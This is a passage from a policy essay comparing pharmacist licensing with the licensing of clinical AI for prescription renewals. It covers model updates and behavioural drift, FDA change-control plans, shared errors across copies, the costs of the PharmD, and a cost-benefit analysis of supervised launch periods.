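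## Whether a licence holds when the system changes

Utah examines Ruth closely before she starts work and only lightly afterwards. This makes sense for a person, because her competence usually changes slowly, she serves one patient at a time, and she takes most of what she knows to her next job. A developer can change an AI overnight, run thousands of copies of it at once, and install it in a clinic very different from the one where reviewers checked it.

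### What changes in an update

A program that renews prescriptions has several parts. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, lists the underlying model, its instructions, how it looks up information and its guardrails among the parts that may change after launch.

An update may change the software's decisions without changing how it looks to the clinic. Swapping the underlying model can affect every answer, while changing the instructions may affect fewer patients. For example, a developer who shortens the interview might drop the question about bleeding, which would mostly matter to people on blood thinners. New data can also change decisions, even if nobody touches the model or its instructions, because a mistake in a new guideline file carries over into every renewal that relies on it.

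The company that holds the licence may not have made the change. Many products run on another firm's model, which that firm updates for its own reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in a company's compliance documents may therefore not be the one its customers are using.

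A developer can ask its supplier for a fixed version of a model, but the model's behaviour may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports changes in a Claude model that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. In June the model used its extra reasoning step in 59% of runs. When the researchers later tried to restore that behaviour, the model used the step every time. They concluded that fixing a model's weights doesn't fix its behaviour, since the company also controls the software that runs the model.

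### Better on average, worse for some patients

Newer models usually do better on medical tests, but not on every question. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers to 12 thyroid scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes moved the answer closer to the guidelines and others moved it further away.

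In *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, ChatGPT-5 matched the reference answer in 65% of cervical cases and the older ChatGPT-4o in 70%. The newer model did better on precancerous changes but worse on cancer, where the match rate fell from 71% to 43%. The percentages imply only 23 cases, seven of them cancer, so the fall is a difference of two patients. Two patients are far too few to show that ChatGPT-5 is worse at cancer, but the fall is a good reason to test the cancer cases separately.

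Other comparisons found steadier results. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) tested successive versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 600 questions from the Chinese medical licensing examination and found little change in performance. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports that ChatGPT improved fairly evenly across neurology topics, while Gemini improved unevenly.

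An update can introduce new mistakes even when the system's overall score holds steady or rises. If, across 1,000 patient cases, an update fixes 30 wrong answers and introduces 10 new ones, accuracy rises by two percentage points, but those 10 patients are worse off than they would have been with the old version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that identified such cases in advance across models and tasks.

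Small gains may also be false. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, simulated updates to conventional prediction models in 12 clinical tasks, accepting any update that scored better on the data used to choose it. On fresh data, 20% of the accepted updates performed the same as the old model or worse. Across all the collections he tested, including non-medical ones, gains of half a percentage point or less were the most likely to be false, at 38% to 64%. A developer who keeps accepting updates like these can make a product worse while its reported scores rise.

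### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Since 2022, federal law has let device makers make some significant changes without a new FDA submission if the FDA agreed to those changes in a predetermined change control plan when it authorised the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan is optional and has three parts: what the maker will change, how it will test each change, and the benefits and risks.

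The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The plan lets the maker speed up the software, provided its accuracy stays above a set level. If a retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, the maker records the change and goes ahead. The plan doesn't mention using a different dose of the drug, so the maker must make a new submission for that change. Ballard Spahr (2025) adds that the maker must follow the agreed testing method exactly to use the plan.

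This arrangement makes sense for software whose maker controls its development. It is harder to use for a product built on another company's general model, because the maker can't describe what that company will release next year. According to Hall Render, the FDA recognises that such changes may be difficult to specify in advance.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on this problem in a discussion paper about generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's approach as modelled on medical training, licensure, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The FDA could therefore adopt much of the licensing idea without issuing licences, although the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

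The options for handling updates range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that current quality rules require new checks when the design changes, but generative AI may drift without a distinct design change.

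The paper isn't binding. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

### The same mistake in every copy

If 100 pharmacists each handle 1,000 renewals and get 0.3% of them wrong, each makes about three mistakes, for a total of 300 in 100,000 cases. One pharmacist tends to overlook kidney tests and another gets careless late in the day, so most patients who get a bad decision from one would get a good decision from another.

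An AI with the same error rate would also make about 300 mistakes in 100,000 cases, but they might all have one cause. For example, it might overlook a dangerous interaction between two drugs that 300 of the patients take together. All 300 would get a bad renewal, and going to another clinic that uses the same AI wouldn't help. In practice the errors would be less consistent, since a language model can answer the same question differently at different times.

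The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. Suppose an update has a one-in-ten chance of introducing a fault that affects 3% of renewals, and otherwise causes no errors. Its expected error rate is 0.3%, the same as the pharmacists', but across 100,000 renewals it would cause either no mistakes or 3,000. A regulator who looked only at the average would treat the update and the pharmacists as equally risky.

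A shared fault is at least easier to find and fix. Reviewers who check 5% of the AI's renewals will see about 15 of the 300 bad ones, all involving the same two drugs. If they check 5% of each pharmacist's work instead, any one pharmacist's sample has an 86% chance of containing no mistakes. Once the AI's fault is found, the developer can correct every copy at once.

Using a second AI to check the first may help less than expected, because both can make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Models trained on similar text could easily share medical mistakes too, though forecasting differs from medicine. A human reviewer may also share some of these mistakes, because a model can learn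 doctors' bad habits from what doctors write. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends that each site test its clinicians and its AI on the same cases to see whether their errors overlap.

A licence that covers many copies of an AI is also harder to suspend. If Utah suspends Ruth, her pharmacy needs a replacement, but suspending an AI that serves 100,000 people would leave them all needing another way to get their tablets, so officials may hesitate to act. A company should have to keep a previous safe version ready, or show that clinicians could take over.

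### Moving to a new clinic

Ruth will make some mistakes in her first week at a new hospital, but she will probably know that she hasn't learned its procedures yet. An AI may give no sign that anything is different. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists laboratory equipment, normal ranges, report formats, patients and workflow among the local conditions that can undermine an earlier test of an AI. An AI that has learned to look for kidney results in one field of the record might miss them at a clinic that stores them as scanned letters.

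Results can also get worse when the AI works as well as before. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of the patients who need a doctor. For every 1,000 patients, it misses one at a clinic where 20 need a doctor, and five at a clinic with older, sicker patients where 100 do. Its agreement rate could still be above 99% at both clinics.

A new clinic should first run the AI silently on its own patients, because a vendor's figures can differ widely from a hospital's own, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. Even 300 cases would probably be enough to catch a badly connected laboratory system, though not a rare fault.

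### Which of pharmacy's checks work for AI

Utah requires Ruth to complete continuing education but not to retake the NAPLEX, so it trusts her to apply what she learns. It should not trust an AI to do the same, even if the developer gave it the latest guidelines.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether 14 models changed their advice when given the text of revised medical recommendations. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 91% of its responses but fully applied it in only 59%. For the strongest model, this gap was 20 percentage points. Without the new text, a model may repeat old advice. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 512 questions where medical knowledge had changed, and the model's answers matched the outdated answers slightly better than the current ones.

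| Check on a pharmacist | Closest equivalent for AI | Does it work yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing education | New training or guidelines, followed by a test of whether the AI applies them | Partly. Developers can update the AI, but no general rule requires the test |
| Renewal every two years | Repeating the original tests and reviewing results with patients | No. The FDA is only considering regular retesting |
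| Discipline | Suspension, recall or a return to an older version | Yes for regulated devices, though a shutdown can affect many patients |
| Certification for pharmacists trained abroad | Testing on local patients and records | Only where a clinic or hospital chooses to do it |

Renewal dates are also a poor fit for software. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had reached ChatGPT-5.2 by December 2025, so a two-year licence for a product that followed those releases would still have been in force after the licensed model was replaced. Regular renewal, as in Bergman's plan, is a useful backstop, but the licence also needs a rule for changes between renewals.

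### AI systems that people already use

Exempting existing pharmacists was fairly safe when the United States made the PharmD compulsory, because they had already met the old licensing requirements and would eventually retire. A law that exempted every existing AI system would be much riskier, because many of them have never passed any outside check.

The more than 1,000 AI tools the FDA has already cleared have the best claim to an exemption, and could keep their current uses until they change significantly. But most of them don't use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) identifies a narrow exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc talks to patients but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision.

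A state could give companies a year to register unreviewed systems that clinicians already rely on, report serious errors and apply for a licence. The exemption during that year should cover only the version in use when the law passes. Otherwise a company could replace the whole model and keep its exemption. Without the one-year limit, a company might keep an outdated model running just to avoid applying.

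Public chatbots are harder to regulate, because a licence requirement for prescribing wouldn't cover a chatbot that only gives advice, and that advice keeps changing. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that the share of language model answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. Banning medical advice from chatbots would be hard to enforce and would take something useful from people with no doctor. A more practical rule would require companies to test whether their chatbots recognise emergencies, and to publish the results for each new version.

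### When a change should need a new licence

A regulator could require a new licence after any change, require one only after a material change (one likely to affect patients' safety), or let the developer make changes freely while reviewers monitor the results. The first option would take the most physician time. If a developer changed its AI once a week and each change required Legion's 1,250 physician reviews, the reviews would take 3,250 hours a year at three minutes each.

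| Rule | Burden | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New licence after any change | Very high, and it delays safety fixes along with everything else | Changes that a supplier makes without telling anyone |
| New licence after a material change | Moderate, if the rule is clear | Small edits with large effects, especially if the developer decides what is material |
| Continuous monitoring only | Steady review work for as long as the AI is in use | Harm that happens before reviewers notice a pattern |

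Monitoring alone would be too slow to detect a rise in rare, serious errors. For example, an update might raise the serious-error rate from 0.1% to 0.3% at a service that handles 500 renewals a day. Reviewers who checked 5% of renewals, and caught every error they saw, would expect to find about seven serious errors in three months instead of two. By then the AI would have made about 135, 90 more than at the old rate.

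The best rule would combine the second and third options, with a test to decide which changes are material. Before each update, the company would run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent requests. Physicians would judge only the cases where the two versions decided differently, without knowing which version made each decision. Reviewing 400 such cases would take 20 hours. An update that introduced serious errors would not go ahead, and one that changed many decisions would need a new supervised period.

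The company would first have to run the old version twice, because some differences are noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from an earlier study of OpenAI's models. At 2.8%, 280 of those 400 differences could appear without any update.

Stored requests also can't show whether a new version asks patients worse questions. The system should therefore always go through a short supervised period when it gets a new underlying model or permission to handle new drugs or new kinds of patient. After that, the company could release the update to 1% of patients first. A fault that affected 0.3% of cases would then reach about three patients out of 1,000, instead of 300 out of 100,000.

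The company could catch changes by suppliers by rerunning a smaller set of test cases every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but the idea is sound and the computing should cost little. If the answers changed by more than they normally vary, the AI would again need a physician's approval for each renewal until someone found out why.

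## What a longer supervised period costs, and who pays

American pharmacy students pay for most of their own supervised training. Developers, clinics, taxpayers or patients would have to pay for the supervision of clinical AI, because there are no students to charge.

### The price of a PharmD

Of the 7,071 people who answered AACP's *2026 Graduating Student Survey* (2026), 81.5% had borrowed to pay for the degree. The median debt among borrowers in 2025 was $170,000 overall, $140,000 at public schools and $200,000 at private ones, according to Student Loan Planner's *3 best student loans for pharmacy school*. Lee Vermeulen, AACP's executive vice president, gave Providence Business News a lower figure, an average of $130,000 to $150,000. The figures roughly agree if his average includes graduates who borrowed nothing.

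Students also lose pay while they train. Pharmacists earned $140,920 on average in 2025, according to Drug Channels (2026), and the PharmD takes at least a year longer than the old bachelor's degree. Appalachian College of Pharmacy, which teaches the doctorate in three years instead of four, advertises the saved year as "the $100K Advantage" (*Pharmacy Degree Lifetime Earnings Value, ROI Cited in Recent Study*, 2026). So a student gives up roughly $100,000 for each added year, not counting tuition.

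The PharmD still pays off for most people who finish it. AACP's *New National Research Highlights Strong Value of a Pharmacy Degree* reports that the economists Joseph Altonji and Zhengren Zhu found it raises lifetime earnings by 68% after tuition and lost pay. But they studied only public universities in Texas and earnings up to 2019. More importantly, nobody trained in the United States can now become a pharmacist without the degree, so the 68% includes the value of being allowed to do the job. If a bachelor's degree still led to a licence, graduates might get most of that gain a year sooner.

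Students who drop out can still owe debt without earning a pharmacist's salary. According to JobRx's *AACP Profile of Pharmacy Students Fall 2024*, about 20% of the class of 2024 left or graduated late, compared with about 10% in 2012.

Some of the tuition pays for supervision. AACP (2025) reports that most schools pay for at least some of their rotations, and that sites increasingly complain about the time teaching takes. Ruth therefore pays tuition to work unpaid, and her school may pass some of that money on to the hospital where she works. Only 26.5% of the people AACP surveyed expected large employers to give schools substantial subsidies where pharmacists are scarce.

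### Fewer applicants and more schools

Interest in pharmacy school has fallen far from its peak. Most of these figures come from JobRx, but the applicant numbers and acceptance rates come from *Prospective healthcare students' perspectives and attitudes on pharmacy*.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 112,000 (2010-11) | 36,833 (2023-24) |
| Applicants | 17,405 (2011-12) | 11,219 (2021-22) |
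| Acceptance rate | 62.1% (2011-12) | 86.5% (2021-22) |
| PharmD students | 63,927 (2014) | 42,312 (2024) |
| PharmDs awarded | 14,905 (2018) | 11,386 (2024) |

Application counts exaggerate the decline because each applicant now applies to fewer schools. The number of applicants has also recovered slightly. Becker's Hospital Review's *US pharmacy school applications rise 6%* reports 12,934 applicants for 2024-25, the second year of growth.

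Some pharmacy schools are closing or merging. Husson University announced in January 2025 that it would close its PharmD programme because of falling enrolment, leaving Maine with one (Bangor Daily News, 2025). The University of Charleston in West Virginia is also closing its school and arranged for some students to transfer. St. Louis College of Pharmacy, founded in 1864, will become part of Washington University after the 2026-27 academic year, according to Higher Ed Dive. More closures or mergers would not be surprising, since ACPE (2026) found that 40 of the 142 programmes had fewer than the 25 teachers it has historically recommended.

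The doctorate is unlikely to have caused all this, because enrolment was still growing in 2014, about fourteen years after schools stopped offering new students the bachelor's degree. The number of schools also rose from 79 in 1997 to 144 in 2019, which explains many of the empty places and some of the closures, but not why fewer people apply.

Retail pharmacy's troubles are a better explanation for the missing applicants. Platt (2026) reports in *The K-Shaped Pharmacy Shakeout* that the country has almost 8,000 fewer retail pharmacies than in 2018, and Drug Channels puts retail pharmacist jobs 14.2% below their 2017 peak. *Community Pharmacies Face Critical Sustainability Challenges in the United States* attributes closures to falling reimbursement, which would have hurt pharmacists with any degree. Vermeulen also blames poor working conditions at the big chains, which young people can see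 for themselves.

The doctorate probably made the decline worse. Ten years ago pharmacists earned 54% more than the average healthcare practitioner, and now they earn 30% more. As that advantage shrinks, an extra year of training becomes harder to justify. The University of Toronto's *2025-2026 Dean's Report* (2026) announces Canada's first three-year programme. Such programmes offer a partial test. If they attract applicants much faster than similar four-year programmes do, the length of the degree is part of the problem.

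### Credential inflation

Credential inflation happens when a job starts to require a higher qualification even though the work hasn't changed much. Brown (2020), in *It is time to rethink the all‐Pharm.D. educational system*, argues that this happened to pharmacy. He finds no compelling reason for abolishing the five-year bachelor's degree, and thinks the single doctorate over-trains many students for jobs that mostly involve dispensing. He also thinks it hurts the best-trained pharmacists, because it is harder to persuade a legislature that some pharmacists should prescribe when they all have the same degree.

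Brown would bring back several tiers of degree. Students could qualify with a bachelor's, and those who wanted clinical work could go on to a PharmD. Schools without the resources for advanced clinical training could offer only the bachelor's.

The best reply is that dispensing jobs are disappearing. Retail employers cut 8,200 pharmacist positions in 2025 while hospitals added 3,000, and nearly half of pharmacists now work outside traditional retail. A student who chose the cheaper degree at 19 could end up qualified mainly for the shrinking half of the profession. Tiers would also cause trouble in a small town with one pharmacist, who would need the higher qualification or have to turn some patients away.

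But Brown is right that one degree doesn't suit every job. In AACP's 2026 survey, 3,062 of the 7,071 graduates planned to do a residency. So pharmacy already has a higher tier for clinical work, while the lowest tier takes at least six years. In *Tiered Training and Licensure for the Future of the Pharmacy Profession*, Alexander, Cooper and colleagues review both sides of a debate among academics on whether to make such tiers official.

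### Two professions that kept the master's degree

Occupational therapists help people regain everyday skills after an illness or injury. In 2015 their American accreditor decided to keep both the master's and the doctorate as entry-to-practice degrees. According to DCOTA's *ACOTE's decision on the entry-level degree for the OT and the OTA* (2015), the reasons included that the two groups of graduates differed on few outcomes and that many institutions weren't equipped to teach the doctorate.

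Two years later the same accreditor announced that the doctorate would be compulsory from 2027. It also wanted therapy assistants to have a bachelor's degree instead of a two-year associate degree, which threatened programmes at community colleges. Colleges objected, and the accreditor suspended the plan, according to Inside Higher Ed. *Do I need my doctor of occupational therapy degree by 2027?* (Iocca, 2020) reports that after two years of talks the two sides agreed that the professional association, not the accreditor, had the authority to change the requirement, and that the association's representative assembly voted in April 2019 to keep both degrees.

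Pharmacy had no such final vote, because ACPE didn't need permission from the schools' association. Occupational therapy students can still avoid what Salus University describes as a third year of full-time study without income. From 2027, the University of Minnesota will admit every student to the master's first and make the doctorate optional, according to its *Differences in Masters vs. Doctorate Degree*. Brown wants something similar for pharmacy.

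Advanced-practice nursing never had a general doctorate requirement to pull back from. In 2004 the American Association of Colleges of Nursing recommended that programmes move from the master's to a Doctor of Nursing Practice by 2015, but in 2015 nurse practitioners could still qualify with a master's. Nurse anaesthetists are the exception, since their accreditor requires a doctorate for students starting from 2022.

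Most states let nurse practitioners prescribe when a master's was their usual qualification, so the history doesn't support Brown's claim that the nursing doctorate provided much of the justification for that power. It does support his broader point, because nursing gained a clinical tier with more authority without requiring every nurse to have a doctorate.

### Who would pay for AI's supervised period

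Human review is fairly cheap. Hospital pharmacists average $151,000 a year, or about $73 an hour before benefits. Having two pharmacists each spend six minutes on every one of 30,000 renewals would take 6,000 hours and cost about $436,000. The same hours from physicians, at an assumed $150 an hour, would cost $900,000. Trials that follow patients' health for months would add to the cost, as would the fees that Bergman and his co-authors want developers to pay.

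A bill of $436,000 would be a negligible expense for Google or OpenAI. Nolla Health, whose acne service starts at $4.99 a month, would need about 87,000 monthly payments at that price to cover it. Time is a bigger barrier than money for small companies. A service with 500 renewals a day could collect 30,000 cases in 60 days, but one with 20 a day would need more than four years.

Large developers could therefore gain from a strict rule even while complaining about it. Once licensed, they would also have a reason to support a higher standard for the next applicant. Existing pharmacists were in a similar position when the PharmD became compulsory. They kept their licences without paying for the new degree, and AACP recalls that employers offered sign-on bonuses during a shortage at the changeover.

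Licensing base models, as Bressman and colleagues propose, would let small companies build on a model that somebody else had already put through a residency. But they would then depend on that model's owner, who could raise the price or launch a competing service.

A regulator shouldn't accept weaker evidence from a small company, because its patients face the same risks. The regulator could instead let the company seek permission for one group of drugs at a time, which needs fewer cases, and collect most of its fees after launch.

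### What waiting costs patients

Patients lose something too if a good AI has to wait. Imagine a service that could handle 10,000 blood-pressure renewals a month, and a state that makes it wait six months while reviewers test it on a small group. I use "serious event" below for something like a stroke or a hospital stay, and all of these numbers are assumptions:

- 5% of the patients would otherwise go a month without tablets.
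- That month causes one additional serious event per 1,000 patients who go without.
- There is a one-in-five chance that the AI has a dangerous fault, which the supervised period would find and the developer would fix.
- The fault would cause a serious event in 1 of every 2,000 renewals. Without a supervised period, it would take six months to find.

Waiting affects 60,000 renewals. About 3,000 patients go without tablets, which causes three serious events. If the AI launches immediately and has the fault, it causes 30 serious events. The chance of the fault is one in five, so waiting prevents six serious events on average. That is more than the three it causes, so on these numbers the state should wait.

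The size of the service makes no difference to that answer, because it multiplies both sides equally. Other assumptions can reverse it:

| What changes | Events caused by waiting | Events prevented by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 6 | Wait |
| 1% would go without tablets | 0.6 | 6 | Wait |
| 40% would go without tablets | 24 | 6 | Launch |
| The chance of a fault is 1 in 20 | 3 | 1.5 | Launch |
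| The wait is 18 months | 9 | 6 | Launch |

The share of patients who would otherwise go without medication probably matters most, because it varies so much from place to place. It might be 1% in a city with plenty of walk-in clinics and 40% around a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. With the other assumptions unchanged, waiting does more harm than good once that share passes 10%. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults have no usual doctor, so waiting could do more harm than good there if roughly half of them would run out. Some would go to urgent care or get an emergency refill from a pharmacist instead. A survey before the next pilot could measure how many would run out.

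The chance of a fault affects the result just as much, but nobody knows that chance before the supervised period. The calculation also leaves out the time and money that other patients would save on appointments. Patients do lose those savings during the wait, but the savings are a poor reason to risk a stroke.

However, patients who would otherwise go without medication don't have to wait. The state could give them priority during the supervised period, with a reviewer approving each renewal. In the original example, two pharmacists could review the requests of these 500 patients a month in a combined 100 hours, for about $7,300. Even if the share were 40%, the monthly cost would be about $58,000. The service would have to identify these patients, which it could do by asking how many tablets they have left and when they can next see a doctor. This would remove most of the harm from waiting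 and keep the protection of review, so a state that cares about access should pay for reviewers before it considers dropping review.

### Who gains from each rule

| Rule | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory PharmD | Schools, through extra tuition; pharmacists already licensed; hospitals that want clinical skills; patients whose pharmacists use those skills | Students |
| Supervised period for AI | Patients, if it finds faults; reviewers; large developers | Developers and their customers; patients who have to wait |
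| Permanent physician approval | Physicians; patients, if the check works | Clinics and insurers; patients where doctors are scarce |
| Early autonomy on a provisional licence | Developers; patients with no other care | Patients harmed by faults, especially if the law caps damages |

A rule can be worthwhile even if some people profit from it, but they shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether it stays. More than 20 years after the PharmD became compulsory, *Re-examining the Entry-to-Practice PharmD Experiment* was still calling for a critical appraisal of the change. By then the change was hard to undo, because every school had built its courses around the doctorate. Federal student loan rules now also depend on the kind of degree. Since July 2026, PharmD students have been able to borrow up to $200,000, twice the limit for graduate degrees that don't count as professional, according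 to AACP's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Final Rule* (2026).

A law that requires a supervised period for AI should therefore end the requirement on a set date, perhaps three years later, unless an independent comparison shows that it has prevented serious errors. The state would have to start collecting data for that comparison on the first day. If the requirement ends, reviewers should still check a random sample, because developers could otherwise avoid review by delaying their launch until then.

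The state could also keep reviewers independent by paying them itself. A $1 charge on each renewal would raise $10,000 a month from the service in the example, more than enough to pay for the 100 hours of review. Taxpayers would need to cover the first few months, before the service had many paying patients. After that, a company with 20 renewals a day would pay about $600 a month, and one with 500 a day would pay about $15,000.
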